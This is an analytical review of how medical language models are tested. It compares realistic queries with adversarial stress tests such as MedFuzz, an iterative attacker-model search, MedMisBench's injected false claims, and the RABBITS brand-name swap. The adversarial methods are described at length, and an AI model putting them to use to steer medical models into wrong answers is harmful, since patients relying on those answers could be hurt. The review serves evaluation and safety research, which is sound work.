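Chang and colleagues call adversarial testing essential for finding technical faults and informing safe deployment, and they want evaluators to use it alongside clinically plausible testing. They argue that the two support different conclusions. If a hidden instruction changes a model's reading of a scan, the hospital needs a defence against tampering, but it still doesn't know how often the model gets ordinary questions wrong. A low error rate on ordinary questions also doesn't show that the model can resist an attacker. Chang and colleagues conclude that the existing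 studies can't support decisions about putting these models into clinical decision-support systems.

In practice the two kinds of test overlap. The adversarial edits in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) imitate common sources of clinical error and misunderstanding. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed exam questions are unrealistic because real patients revise their stories, leave things out and add emotional or irrelevant details. Their program keeps changing a question until the model fails or the attempts run out, and its edits include distracting stories and data-entry errors. Chang and colleagues had coded an earlier version of this study as intentional misrepresentation.

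### Counting what people write

Two physicians' sense of which inputs are plausible is weak evidence when someone could count how often those inputs appear in medical records. In *Examining patterns in medication documentation of trade and generic names*, Summers, Ruderman and colleagues (2017) counted the use of brand and generic names for 20 common drugs in the records of 9,763 patients at a Toronto family practice. For these drugs, 45% of the records used only brand names, 32% used only generic names and 23% used both.

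The use of brand names varied widely between drugs, which the averages don't show. The generic name metformin appeared in 1,677 of 1,681 records, while sildenafil appeared in only 41 of 548, because nearly everyone wrote "Viagra". Replacing "sildenafil" with "Viagra" therefore produces the wording a model would usually have received at that practice, whereas "Glucophage" in place of "metformin" would have been very rare there. Reviewers who judge brand names as a single category can't distinguish between these two changes.

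Physicians' use of brand names also varies between countries. *The Case for Reforming Drug Naming* cites an analysis of US outpatient visits in 2003, in which physicians prescribed drugs with generic versions by brand name a median of 79% of the time. In England, physicians reached a generic prescribing rate of 80%. Software also influences which name they use. When a Toronto doctor typed "lip", the record system offered Lipitor but not its generic name, atorvastatin. Counts from medical records may therefore be a poor guide to which names patients use in messages, and those would need a separate count.

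We can learn which tasks matter from logs of models already in use. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, gave 28 physicians at a European hospital a model built into the record system. In a month the physicians held 482 conversations with it, most often to summarize records, find information or draft notes. Chang and colleagues excluded studies of tools used only for summarizing, so their picture of plausible use omits one of these physicians' main tasks.

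Reviewers can also use logs to connect a form of wording to errors in care. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a model in 2024. They found fabricated content in 50 records, most often because the model had expanded an acronym incorrectly or got a drug name wrong, and actively harmful recommendations in 115 records, 67 of which reached the final documentation. These totals don't show how many of the harmful recommendations began with a misread abbreviation, but a reviewer with the records could find out. That count would be better evidence for testing abbreviations than an opinion that they are realistic.

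A tester could combine these sources by starting with a question a clinician asked and changing only words for which the records show an alternative. The tester could then weight each failure by how often that form of the question appears in the records. This method covers only wordings that people have already used, so it would miss a dangerous input that nobody has sent yet.

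## The view that tests should search for the worst case

Some researchers argue for worst-case tests, which search for the change most likely to make a model fail. They want to find dangerous inputs before anyone sends them.

Their argument starts with the number of users. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in 2025, according to *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026). Between 5% and 12% of the conversations collected for that paper from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan concerned health, depending on the country. If each of the 700 million users held one conversation a week and 5% were about health, ChatGPT would handle 35 million health conversations a week. A wording that appears in one of every 100,000 of these would appear 350 times a week. A doctor who misreads an odd phrase may harm one patient, but a model could repeat the mistake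 in all 350 conversations.

Averages can hide such failures. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate the safety of ChatGPT's health answers from 1 to 7. The median conversation scored 6 in every country, yet 21% to 26% of conversations contained an answer rated 3 or lower, the paper's threshold for high risk. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports a similar pattern on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The best models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower. Neither finding required a search, though, and the case for searching depends on inputs too rare to show up in a sample of ordinary conversations.

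A search also generates new questions each time, so a model can't memorize them before the test. Pan and colleagues argue that developers end up optimizing their models for any well-known test, so its scores stop measuring medical ability.

### How an automated search works

Software testers have long fed programs unexpected input until something breaks, a practice called fuzzing. *MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to MedQA with two language models, one being tested and one acting as the attacker. The tested model answers the original question, explains its reasoning and rates its confidence in each option. If the answer is right, the attacker receives all of this and the answer key, plans a change that might push the tested model towards a wrong option, and rewrites the question. The tested model then answers the new version with no memory of the earlier one.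 If it is still right, the attacker analyses why the change failed and tries another. The loop ends when the tested model gets the question wrong or the attacker reaches its limit, which was five attempts in this study.

Ness and colleagues told the attacker, GPT-4, to add only details about the patient, such as income or country of origin, that appeal to stereotypes but aren't medical evidence. One question describes a six-year-old boy with anaemia, severe bone pain and curved red blood cells. The correct diagnosis is sickle cell disease. GPT-4 added that his family was poor, used herbal remedies and came from a region where haemoglobin C, a different inherited variant, is more common. GPT-3.5 then changed its diagnosis to haemoglobin C.

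The table shows accuracy on MedQA after each attempt, as reported in Microsoft Research's *MedFuzz*, a shorter account of the same work.

| Model | Original | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.4% | 74.4% | 72.6% | 69.1% | 62.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.3% | 77.4% | 70.6% | 68.6% | 66.2% |
| BioMistral-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 58.0% | 56.0% | 54.4% |
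| GPT-3.5 | 64.2% | 48.5% | 41.2% | 36.8% | 33.0% |

The attacker overturned about 15% of GPT-4's correct answers with one attempt and 29% with four, so the result depends on how many attempts the test allows.

Some answers may also have been overturned by chance. To check this for the boy with sickle cell disease, Ness and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 control versions of the added text, with the same length and grammar but different content. In one, his parents are researchers who trust modern medicine. None of the 30 shifted the model's answer as much as the original edit. But this case was one of four overturned answers that the doctors on the team had picked out as interesting, and the other three had p-values of 0.1 or more.

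### What the figure of 94% counts

A later search by Pan and colleagues produced the widely circulated figure that 94% of a model's correct answers fail under pressure. They tested 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they drew 100 MedQA questions that it had answered correctly, changed the instructions to say that more than one option could be correct, and gave an attacker up to five rounds. The attacker could use or combine six kinds of change. The table applies them to the invented case of the man with a cough, where the original answer is losartan.

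| Change | Example | Answer the test counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | "None of the options are correct" replaces losartan in the list | None of the options are correct |
| Question inversion | "Which drugs are not the best replacement?" | Enalapril, labetalol and ramipril |
| Choice expansion | Atenolol, clonidine, doxazosin and hydralazine join the list | Losartan |
| Narrative distraction | "His sister's dog recently had kennel cough." | Losartan |
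| Cognitive bait | "Most doctors here would choose ramipril." | Losartan |
| Physiological impossibility | A temperature of 48°C replaces a normal one, and a new option says that the text contains impossible information | The new option |

Three of these changes deliberately alter the correct answer, so the study also measures whether a model changes its answer when it should. Question inversion was the most effective, overturning 60% of answers on average. It is also strict, because the model has to name every drug in the set. A model that rejected enalapril and ramipril but not labetalol would fail, even though it ruled out both drugs likely to keep the man coughing.

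Even before any attack, the new instruction lowered median accuracy from 86% to 80% and the scores of three models by more than 35%. Some of the overturned answers may therefore be due to the instruction rather than the attacks.

The article's main text calls 94% the median across models, while a figure caption calls it the mean. The median is more likely because the mean can't be much above 92%. The article gives failure rates of 86.7% for proprietary models and 98% for open ones, and at least eight of the 16 models are proprietary. Either way, for a typical model the attacker found a failing version of about 94 questions in 100 within five rounds. This is not the share of altered questions that models got wrong. The most resistant model, o4-mini, failed on 69% of its questions.

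Pan and colleagues then extended the test to 192 HealthBench cases and the six models that scored best on them. The attacker picked a marking criterion that the model's first answer had met, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, and rewrote the user's message once. On average, the new answer violated that criterion in 76% of cases. This is stronger evidence than the 94% because repeated attempts can't have inflated it. However, the attacker chose which criterion to target, and a long answer can miss a criterion on a second run even if nobody edits the question. The differences between the six models' failure rates could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43), so the result doesn't show which is safest.

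### The same pressure on every question

Two other studies from 2026 stress-test newer models with changes fixed in advance rather than found by search, so the scores don't depend on how many times an attacker tried.

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added one false sentence supporting a wrong option to each of 10,932 questions. For the man with a cough, the sentence might be "Hospital protocol requires ramipril for any cough caused by lisinopril." The study tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ran some at two levels of reasoning effort. Mean accuracy over all questions fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Of the answers that were right at first, 51.5% became wrong, and most of these switched to the option the false sentence supported.

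The effect depended heavily on the claim's apparent source. False sentences attributed to an authority, such as a guideline or a hospital protocol, overturned 69.5% of correct answers. False sentences stated as plain fact overturned 65.2%, and those attributed to the patient overturned only 18.5%. Mistaken patients are probably much more common in care than false guidelines, so the average across all three may exaggerate the everyday risk.

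Models also did much better when they had other information to weigh against the false claim. When the prompt included a true sentence for the correct option as well as a false one for every wrong option, mean accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as without any added text. On the hardest questions, the false sentence overturned 81.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers without a web search tool and 16.1% with one, though each figure is based on only about 30 answers.

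A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 answers and judged that 38.2% were wrong, relied on the false claim and could do serious harm. But the reviewed answers were wrong more often than those in the full test (84%, compared with 47% to 70% for the same three models), so 38.2% is too high an estimate of how often a false claim leads to a dangerous answer, even within this test.

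*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, the newest of which was GPT-5.2, and changed only the answer options. Adding plausible wrong options lowered accuracy. On MedQA, Qwen 2.5 72B lost 7 points when a second wrong option was added and another 4 when a third was added. Some loss is inevitable because guessing succeeds less often when there are more options.

Guo and colleagues also replaced the correct option with "None of the above". On difficult real cases published in the JAMA journals, GPT-5.2 chose the replacement only about half the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer. It chose the replacement 25% of the time when it read "I don't know" and 20% when it read "I need assistance". The researchers treat the three phrases as equivalent, since each avoids a wrong answer. But a model that is confident in a wrong answer is unlikely to pick "I don't know", so part of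 the difference may reflect overconfidence instead of sensitivity to wording.

According to the paper's abstract, merely offering "I don't know" alongside the other options makes models choose more wrong answers. When GPT-5.2 answered without written reasoning, its share of wrong choices rose by 3% on the JAMA cases and fell by 2% on MedQA. Each set had 400 questions and the temperature was 0.7, so both changes could be due to chance.

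### Why a search result is not a failure rate in care

The 94% and the 51.5% both cover only questions that the model first answered correctly, so its answers can get worse but can't improve. Suppose the correct answer is losartan, and a model picks losartan half the time and labetalol the other half. The question enters the test only if the model picks losartan first. It will then get the next version wrong half the time, even if the edit is harmless. If it picks labetalol first, the test excludes the question and never records a switch to losartan.

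A search also stops at the first failure and doesn't count how many versions the model got right before it. Suppose each altered version of a question has a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer, independently of the others. The model then has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of getting all 20 versions right, so a search of up to 20 versions will find a failure 64% of the time, even though a patient who sends one version faces a 5% risk of a wrong answer.

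| Versions tried | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |

In practice, a model's failures on different versions of a question aren't independent, because the versions all test the same medical knowledge. At the other extreme, a model might fail every version of 5% of questions and no version of the rest. Its average failure rate would still be 5%, but a search would find failures on only 5% of questions, however long it ran. The MedFuzz results fall between these extremes. If each attempt on GPT-4 had independently overturned 15% of the remaining correct answers, four attempts would have overturned 48% instead of 29%.

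Repetition doesn't fully explain the 94% either. Five independent rounds would produce that figure only if each had a 43% chance of success, so the changes themselves must be effective.

Risk builds up for people who ask often. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that only about one conversation in five contained a high-risk answer, but 52% to 62% of users, depending on the country, had received at least one. Participants averaged about 12 health conversations each. If each conversation had carried an independent 20% risk, 93% of people with 12 conversations would have received a high-risk answer. The real figure is lower, probably because some people asked far more often than others and because risky answers were concentrated in questions about symptoms and existing conditions.

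### When the search changes the right answer

An attacker can also succeed by changing the question so that a different answer is correct. If it adds that the man with the cough has only one kidney, supplied by a narrowed artery, losartan and the two ACE inhibitors could damage that kidney, so labetalol becomes the best choice.

Searching makes this problem worse because it selects edits that lead to answers being marked wrong. Suppose 5 of every 100 proposed edits cause a key shift. A careful model will be marked wrong on all 5 because the key is outdated. If it also makes real mistakes on 5% of the other 95, the search will find about ten failures, and about half of them will be errors in the test.

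Ness and colleagues mainly relied on instructing the attacker to keep the correct answer and add no medical evidence. Doctors on the team then reviewed ten of the overturned answers. The instructions didn't fully work even in the sickle cell case, where Ness and colleagues concede that the added family and regional history makes the wrong diagnoses more likely. The keyed answer is still correct because the boy's blood still contains curved cells.

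Pan and colleagues restricted the attacker to the six kinds of change and made it start from the original question in every round, so that small alterations couldn't accumulate. Two physicians checked samples of the altered questions and judged 96% of the inverted MedQA questions valid and 97% of those with impossible values, but only 86% of those with extra options. Extra options are risky because a plausible addition may also be correct. For example, adding candesartan, a close relative of losartan, to the cough question's options would give it two right answers.

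Zhou and colleagues used a language model to discard questions where adding a false sentence might make the wrong option true. People reviewed 89 items and judged that the original answer still held in 84.3% of them, and that the added sentence was clearly false in only 73.0%.

Guo and colleagues relied on the exams' own answer keys. When they removed the correct option, "None of the above" was right only if no remaining option was reasonable. Without losartan, labetalol would be a defensible choice for the man with the cough, but the test would mark it wrong. Pan and colleagues' answer negation has the same weakness.

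A high validity rate among all altered questions doesn't show that the failures found by a search are valid, because faulty questions are more likely to end up among those failures. Physicians would need to check the specific cases where the search overturned the model's answer.

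## Brand and generic drug names

All three views give a reason to test brand names. "Zestril" and "lisinopril" refer to the same drug, people write both in ordinary care, and a model that misreads one could recommend a dangerous dose. The main test of this edit found that most models did worse when brand names replaced generic ones. It also showed that the two kinds of name are often not interchangeable. The explanation offered for the lower scores doesn't fit the test's data well.

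### How drugs get their names

A drug usually has a chemical name, a generic name and a brand name. Global Health NOW's *Why Do Prescription Drugs Have Such Crazy Names* (2024) uses ibuprofen as an example. Its chemical name, 2-(4-isobutylphenyl) propionic acid, describes the molecule. "Ibuprofen" is the generic name, which the World Health Organization approves for use worldwide, and "Advil" is a brand name. According to Lynch's *Overview of Generic Medications and Medication Naming* (2025), a drug in the United States receives both its generic and its brand name when the regulator approves it.

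A generic name contains a stem that shows the type of drug. The "-profen" in ibuprofen and ketoprofen marks them as anti-inflammatory painkillers. In the invented case of the man with a cough, "-pril" marks enalapril and ramipril as ACE inhibitors. Their US brand names, Vasotec and Altace, don't share an ending.

Drug names also differ between countries. Americans say "acetaminophen" for the drug most other countries call paracetamol, and Tylenol is a brand of it. Brand names vary much more than generic names. *The use of generic versus brand names in (clinical) pharmacology education* (Slezáková, Rychlíčková and colleagues, 2026) gives "Agen" as a brand of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug that Americans know as Norvasc.

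Slezáková and colleagues surveyed 61 pharmacology teachers in 23 European countries. Nearly all taught with generic names, and most of them mentioned brand names only sometimes. But the teachers said that brand names are widely used in prescribing, even in countries that require generic ones, and some noted that patients often know only the brand. Exam questions are therefore a poor sample of the drug names a model will be given in clinical care.

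*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects 230 questions about doses of two over-the-counter painkillers, including 145 questions from Reddit. Some people asked about paracetamol by its generic name and others by the brand name Tylenol. A model that doesn't connect the two names could tell someone who has already taken the daily limit of paracetamol that Tylenol is safe.

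*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) lists a related error among the system's failures. The patient had a prescription for Zapain, which combines codeine with paracetamol. The system took it for a combination of tramadol and acetaminophen, the American name for paracetamol, and based its recommendations on the wrong opioid.

### Building the RABBITS test

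Gallifant and colleagues released their brand-name test, RABBITS, in June 2024. They started from RxNorm, the US National Library of Medicine's drug vocabulary, and narrowed its list of names in stages.

| Stage | Generic names | Brand names |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs taken from RxNorm | 2,271 | 6,961 |
| Two authors remove names that overlap with ordinary words, such as "today" and "perform" | 581 | 4,297 |
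| GPT-4o removes brands with a different main ingredient and brands mainly for animals | 563 | 3,050 |
| A physician chooses one brand for each generic name | 525 | 525 |

The team added the last two stages after finding problems in its first attempt. A program had replaced the drug names in the questions and answer options, and two authors had checked that the replacements were correct. Two physicians then found many swaps that matched the list but made no sense in the question. The team cleaned the list and ran the program again, and the same physicians removed any question that was still ambiguous or inconsistent.

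Gallifant and colleagues kept 378 of 1,271 MedQA questions and 348 of 4,180 MedMCQA questions. The MedQA questions needed 816 swaps from generic to brand and only 5 in the other direction, which shows that the exam seldom uses brand names. They therefore report results only for swaps from generic to brand. They don't report how many questions the two physicians rejected or how often the physicians disagreed.

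### Six kinds of faulty swap

The physicians' list of faults is probably the most useful part of the work for anyone designing another test. In the table, the trimethoprim example comes from the paper and the others are invented.

| Kind of fault | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A combination brand becomes a single drug | "Zestoretic" becomes "lisinopril" | The patient no longer takes hydrochlorothiazide, the other ingredient |
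| A brand replaces part of a combination | "Trimethoprim/sulfamethoxazole" becomes "Proloprim/sulfamethoxazole" | Clinicians don't write the combination this way |
| The brand is for animals | "Meloxicam" becomes "Metacam" | A human patient takes a drug for dogs and cats |
| The brand is the wrong formulation | "Intravenous metronidazole" becomes "intravenous MetroGel" | MetroGel is a gel for the skin |
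| The body makes or contains the substance | "Her thyroxine is low" becomes "Her Synthroid is low" | The blood test measures a hormone, and she may not take any tablets |
| The substance occurs in food | "He avoids caffeine" becomes "He avoids NoDoz" | He may now be drinking coffee |

Some of these faults only make the text odd, but others change the medical facts of the question. Suppose a question asks why a patient on Zestoretic, which combines lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide, has low sodium. The cause is probably hydrochlorothiazide, and replacing "Zestoretic" with "lisinopril" removes that drug from the case.

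The six faults suggest that two drug names are interchangeable in a question if they stand for the same active ingredients, in a form that suits the patient and the route described, and if the name in the question refers to a medicine the patient takes. Replacing "lisinopril" with "Zestril" meets these conditions in the case of the man with a cough.

Questions about doses need a further condition, because a brand name can also specify a strength and a limit. Kousar and colleagues took their answer key from US product labels. The label for Extra Strength Tylenol allows 1,000 mg every six hours but no more than 3,000 mg in 24 hours, while the general daily maximum for acetaminophen is 4,000 mg. If a question asks whether someone can take 1,000 mg of acetaminophen four times a day, the correct answer is yes under the general maximum. Replacing "acetaminophen" with "Extra Strength Tylenol" changes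 the answer to no, because the same daily total exceeds the label's limit.

Models do poorly on such questions whichever name they contain. The eight models that Kousar and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.6 Terra, answered between 44.8% and 62.2% correctly and approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the rules prohibit. The experiment didn't compare brand names with generic ones, so it can't show whether brand names led to more errors.

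Strict curation can also exclude useful cases. Zapain is a combination brand, so a test that removes combinations because they are hard to swap can't detect the error the NHS system made. A tester could keep such drugs by swapping the whole combination at once, for instance "codeine and paracetamol" for "Zapain", and checking that the strengths match.

### What happened to the scores

Gallifant and colleagues tested 23 models. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of seven models answered correctly with the original drug names and with brand names. It also shows the average for all 23.

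| Model | MedQA, original | MedQA, brand | MedMCQA, original | MedMCQA, brand | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 88.4 | 90.5 | 86.5 | −2.9 |
| GPT-4 | 92.3 | 89.9 | 91.7 | 88.8 | −2.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.7 | 83.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | −4.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.1 | 72.8 | 78.2 | 66.7 | −6.9 |
| Phi-3-medium | 58.5 | 53.4 | 72.4 | 60.3 | −8.5 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 70.6 | 73.0 | 68.1 | 73.9 | +4.1 |
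| GPT-3.5 | 96.3 | 96.0 | 98.3 | 97.7 | −0.4 |
| All 23 models | | | | | −3.9 |

Averaged over the two datasets, Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 69.7% and GPT-4o's from 90.4% to 87.4%. The paper gives no significance tests, but its percentages allow a rough check. Llama-3-70B answered 272 of the 348 MedMCQA questions correctly before the swap and 232 after it. The evidence for a real drop would be weakest if all 76 questions it first got wrong became right and 116 it first got right became wrong. Even then, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.005, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

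The result for GPT-4o is less certain. It answered 21 fewer of the 726 questions correctly, a drop that would be statistically significant unless more than about 100 questions had switched between right and wrong. The paper doesn't report how many did.

The preprint's abstract describes "a consistent performance drop" of 1% to 10%, and Gallifant and colleagues kept that range in the abstract of the version published in November 2024. But in the preprint's own figures, two models improved, two fell by less than half a point, and three lost more than 11 points on MedMCQA. Two of the four models that improved or barely changed, phi-1 and phi-1.5, had scored so close to random guessing that their scores had little room to fall.

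GPT-3.5's score is hard to believe. It beat GPT-4 on MedQA in RABBITS but scored far below it in the MedFuzz study. The RABBITS questions all mention drugs and may be easier, but that would hardly explain why GPT-3.5 scored 32 points higher than in MedFuzz and GPT-4 only 5 points higher. Gemini 1.5 Flash also beat the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro by almost 10 points. A scoring error could explain both results, though the RABBITS paper doesn't discuss them, and the test's public leaderboard on Hugging Face repeated the GPT-3.5 figure. GPT-3.5's tiny loss is therefore not reliable evidence that it handles brand names well, although leaving out GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash changes the average fall only from 3.9 to 4.2 points.

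### Did the models remember the exam?

To check whether models knew the brand names, Gallifant and colleagues gave them multiple-choice questions that only required matching brand names to generic names. The larger models scored above 97%.

This doesn't entirely rule out gaps in knowledge as a cause. Each MedQA question contained about two swapped names, so if a model fails to match 3% of names, about 6% of questions would contain at least one it doesn't know. The model wouldn't get all of these questions wrong, because some of the names don't matter to the diagnosis or treatment. Gaps in knowledge could therefore account for part of the average fall, but probably not for the 11.5 points that Llama-3-70B lost on MedMCQA.

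Gallifant and colleagues favour another explanation, that the models' training data included the test questions (contamination). They searched Dolma, a public collection of training text with 3.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), for runs of eight tokens from each question. By this measure, Dolma contained 99.2% of the MedQA test questions and 34.1% of the MedMCQA questions.

Changing the drug names lowered scores by an average of 2.4 points on MedQA and 5.4 on MedMCQA. If the models had depended on remembered wording, the larger fall should have been on MedQA. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the difference in contamination explains this pattern, presumably because a model that has memorized a long question can still recognize it after a name or two has changed. That may be true, but then memorization protected the MedQA scores, which makes it harder to argue that memorization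 caused the fall.

OLMo-1.7-7B, which was trained only on Dolma, lost no accuracy on MedQA and about 3 points, or ten questions, on MedMCQA. But it answered only 31.2% of the MedQA questions correctly, when guessing among four options would give 25%. Its training text supposedly contained nearly all of these questions, but it had evidently not memorized many of the answers.

The overlap figure may be too high. The leaderboard describes the MedQA questions as having appeared in Dolma "to some extent". If a single shared run of words counts as overlap, a long case is likely to match somewhere, because many cases contain stock phrases such as "comes to the physician because of". MedMCQA's questions are shorter and have fewer chances to match, so question length may partly explain the gap between MedQA's 99% and MedMCQA's 34%.

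Better evidence for memorization comes from an appendix on versions of Llama 3 that other developers had trained further on medical material. The unmodified Llama-3-8B scored 60% with the original names and 53% with brand names, while one of the medical versions scored 85% and 70%. The extra training therefore raised the score by 25 points on the original wording but by 17 on the brand-name wording, so about a third of the apparent improvement depended on the drug names used in the exam. The difference was small for the 70-billion-parameter model, where a medical version lost 9 points with brand names and the unmodified one lost 7. This comparison also can't show whether the extra training included the test questions or only other questions in the same style.

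A simpler explanation is that brand names appear much less often in training data. In Dolma, the median generic name on the team's list appeared 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. In the Pile, an older collection, the medians were 28,074 and 19. A few examples could be enough for a model to learn that Altace is ramipril, but too few for it to learn as much about Altace's effects as about ramipril's. It would then pass the matching test and fail a question about side effects.

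*Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* offers some indirect support. On terms outside their vocabulary, its two small spelling detectors had lower odds of a correct prediction for brand names than for generic names, by about half for one and two-thirds for the other. On more familiar terms, one detector was only slightly worse on brand names and the other showed no clear difference.

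### Clues in the name

Swapping in a brand name also removes the stem that identifies the drug's class. In the invented case, the options are enalapril, labetalol, losartan and ramipril. A model that knows only that drugs ending in "-pril" cause coughs can rule out two of them. With the brand names Vasotec, Trandate, Cozaar and Altace, it can't rule out any, so the question is harder even though the answer key is still correct.

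Models do use these endings to infer what a drug is. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented drugs such as "dimicillin", which combines a meaningless beginning with the ending used for penicillin-type antibiotics. They asked ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, what each drug was. The options were the definition implied by the ending, two unrelated definitions and "non-existent drug". Models chose the implied definition more often for these names than for entirely meaningless names, and the effect was stronger in larger models. In a second experiment with open-ended questions, two models with extra medical training were the most likely to treat invented drugs as real.

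Mo and colleagues then measured how far models rely on the ending of a real drug's name. They compared the probability a model assigns to the correct definition for four versions of the name. The probabilities below are invented.

| Version | Example | Probability of the correct definition |
|---|---|---|
| Real beginning, real ending | lisinopril | 0.90 |
| False beginning, real ending | dimipril | 0.75 |
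| Real beginning, false ending | lisinoglim | 0.25 |
| False beginning, false ending | dimiglim | 0.20 |

The real name adds 0.70 to the probability (0.90 − 0.20). The ending alone adds 0.55, so its share is 0.55 / 0.70, or 79%. The beginning alone adds 0.05, or 7%. The remaining 14% appears only when both parts are present, which suggests that the model has learned about the specific drug. The paper classes a drug as dependent on its ending if the ending's share is the largest by at least 10 percentage points. It averages the shares over ten sets of false names and sets aside drugs for which the real name adds too little to measure reliably.

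By this rule, Qwen2.5-7B depended on the ending for 206 of 653 drugs, or 32%, and on the whole name for 157. OLMo-3-7B depended on the ending for 18% and Meditron3-7B, a medical model, for 31%. In a multiple-choice test, Qwen gave the correct definition the highest probability in 92.8% of trials with drugs it recognized by their endings and 93.2% with drugs it recognized by their whole names. A high score on questions with generic names therefore can't show whether a model recognizes the whole name or only the ending. This matters when drugs with the same ending have different properties, and Mo and colleagues found that models sometimes mixed up such drugs.

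This could help explain why MedMCQA scores fell further than MedQA scores. A long MedQA case includes symptoms and test results as well as drug names, while a short MedMCQA question may contain little besides the names. But Mo and colleagues didn't test brand names, and Gallifant and colleagues didn't check whether drugs with informative endings caused most of the errors. The detailed measurements also come from three models with about 7 billion parameters, so they may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

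Relying on a name can also mislead a model about what a medicine contains. In *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked eight models for the ingredients of 220 traditional Chinese medicines. The models were GPT-3.5 and seven small models, five of which specialized in Chinese medicine. All eight got most of the lists wrong. They often took the names literally or listed only the herb in the name and a few common herbs. One specialized model included liquorice in 153 of its 220 answers, although only 55 of the medicines contain it.

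Li and colleagues also had the models classify lists of ingredients as correct or incorrect, after replacing half of the ingredients in half of the lists. Accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing. It rose to 82% when a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters had access to entries from the official Chinese pharmacopoeia. Looking up the name may work well for Western brand names too, but the pharmacopoeia entries contained the answers, so the improvement shows only that the model could use a reference work.

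Sometimes a model can identify two names as the same drug but doesn't use that fact in its answer. Chen and colleagues got better answers to their illogical letter requests by telling the models that they could refuse and that they should first recall the facts about the drugs. With this prompt, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused and gave the right reason in 47 of 50 cases. An exam question contains no such false premise, but the result suggests a simple addition to the brand-name test. The tester could ask the model to write down each drug's generic name before it answers and see whether it regains the lost points.

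### Do doctors know the brand names?

Doctors also struggle with brand names. In a 2017 study by Davis and colleagues, cited by Slezáková and colleagues, hospital staff and medical students had to give the generic names for 20 brands (ten common, five high-risk and five uncommon). Only 36% of participants had an acceptable result. Medical students did worst, which Slezáková and colleagues take as a sign that people learn brand names at work and not at university.

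The 36% is the share of participants who reached a pass mark, while the models' 97% is the share of names they matched, so the two figures aren't comparable. The participants also had to recall each generic name, whereas the models could choose it from a list. A fair comparison would give doctors both versions of the RABBITS questions. Their scores might well fall by more than 4 points, since the brand-name version removes the same clues for them.

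Even so, doctors' ignorance of brand names is a weak excuse for a model. A doctor who has never heard of Zapain will usually notice that and look it up, but the NHS system treated its wrong guess as fact. A hospital might also want a model because its staff don't know every brand. The human result is more useful as a reason for caution about Gallifant and colleagues' reading of the lower scores, which is that models may be memorizing instead of reasoning, since few people would say that a junior doctor who knows ramipril but not Altace can't reason about medicine.

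Models can also use either brand or generic names in their answers. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) asked 41 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, for advice on 19 mental health cases, each written as if it came from a clinician, a relative or the patient. Among responses that named one of three drugs, the following shares used the brand name, alone or with the generic name.

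| Drug and brand | Clinician asking | Relative asking | Patient asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| Aripiprazole (Abilify) | 13% | 31% | 37% |
| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) | 67% | 85% | 85% |

The brand name may help patients who know only that name. But a third of the responses to patients and relatives that referred to lisdexamfetamine used only the brand name, Vyvanse. Someone who already has a prescription for lisdexamfetamine might not notice that Vyvanse is the same drug. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP, 2024) lists using both names on prescriptions and labels as a way to prevent mix-ups, and a model could also give both.

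The study can't show why models use more brand names with patients. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in every case except the two that involved no disorder, while the other versions usually described only the symptoms. The versions also differed in style. Flathers and colleagues mention marketing and a change of tone for lay readers as possible causes. The study also doesn't test whether models understand brand names in a question.

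### What would settle the matter

No one seems to have published a rerun of RABBITS on 2026 models. Gallifant and colleagues kept the full altered dataset private to prevent it from leaking into training data, and they directed other developers to the leaderboard. In August 2024 the leaderboard's instructions for submitting new results read "coming soon". By February 2025 the results file in AIM-Harvard's *rabbits-leaderboard* hadn't changed for eight months. The 4-point figure therefore comes from models that developers have since replaced several times, and newer models may lose less.

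A rerun would say more if it could also separate the possible causes, which predict different results.

| Possible cause | What a new test should find |
|---|---|
| Models remember the exam's wording | Brand names do little harm in questions written after the model's training |
| Models have seen the brand names too rarely | Scores fall for rare brands and hardly at all for common ones such as Tylenol |
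| Brand names hide the drug's class | Scores fall mainly for drugs with informative endings and recover when the question states the class |
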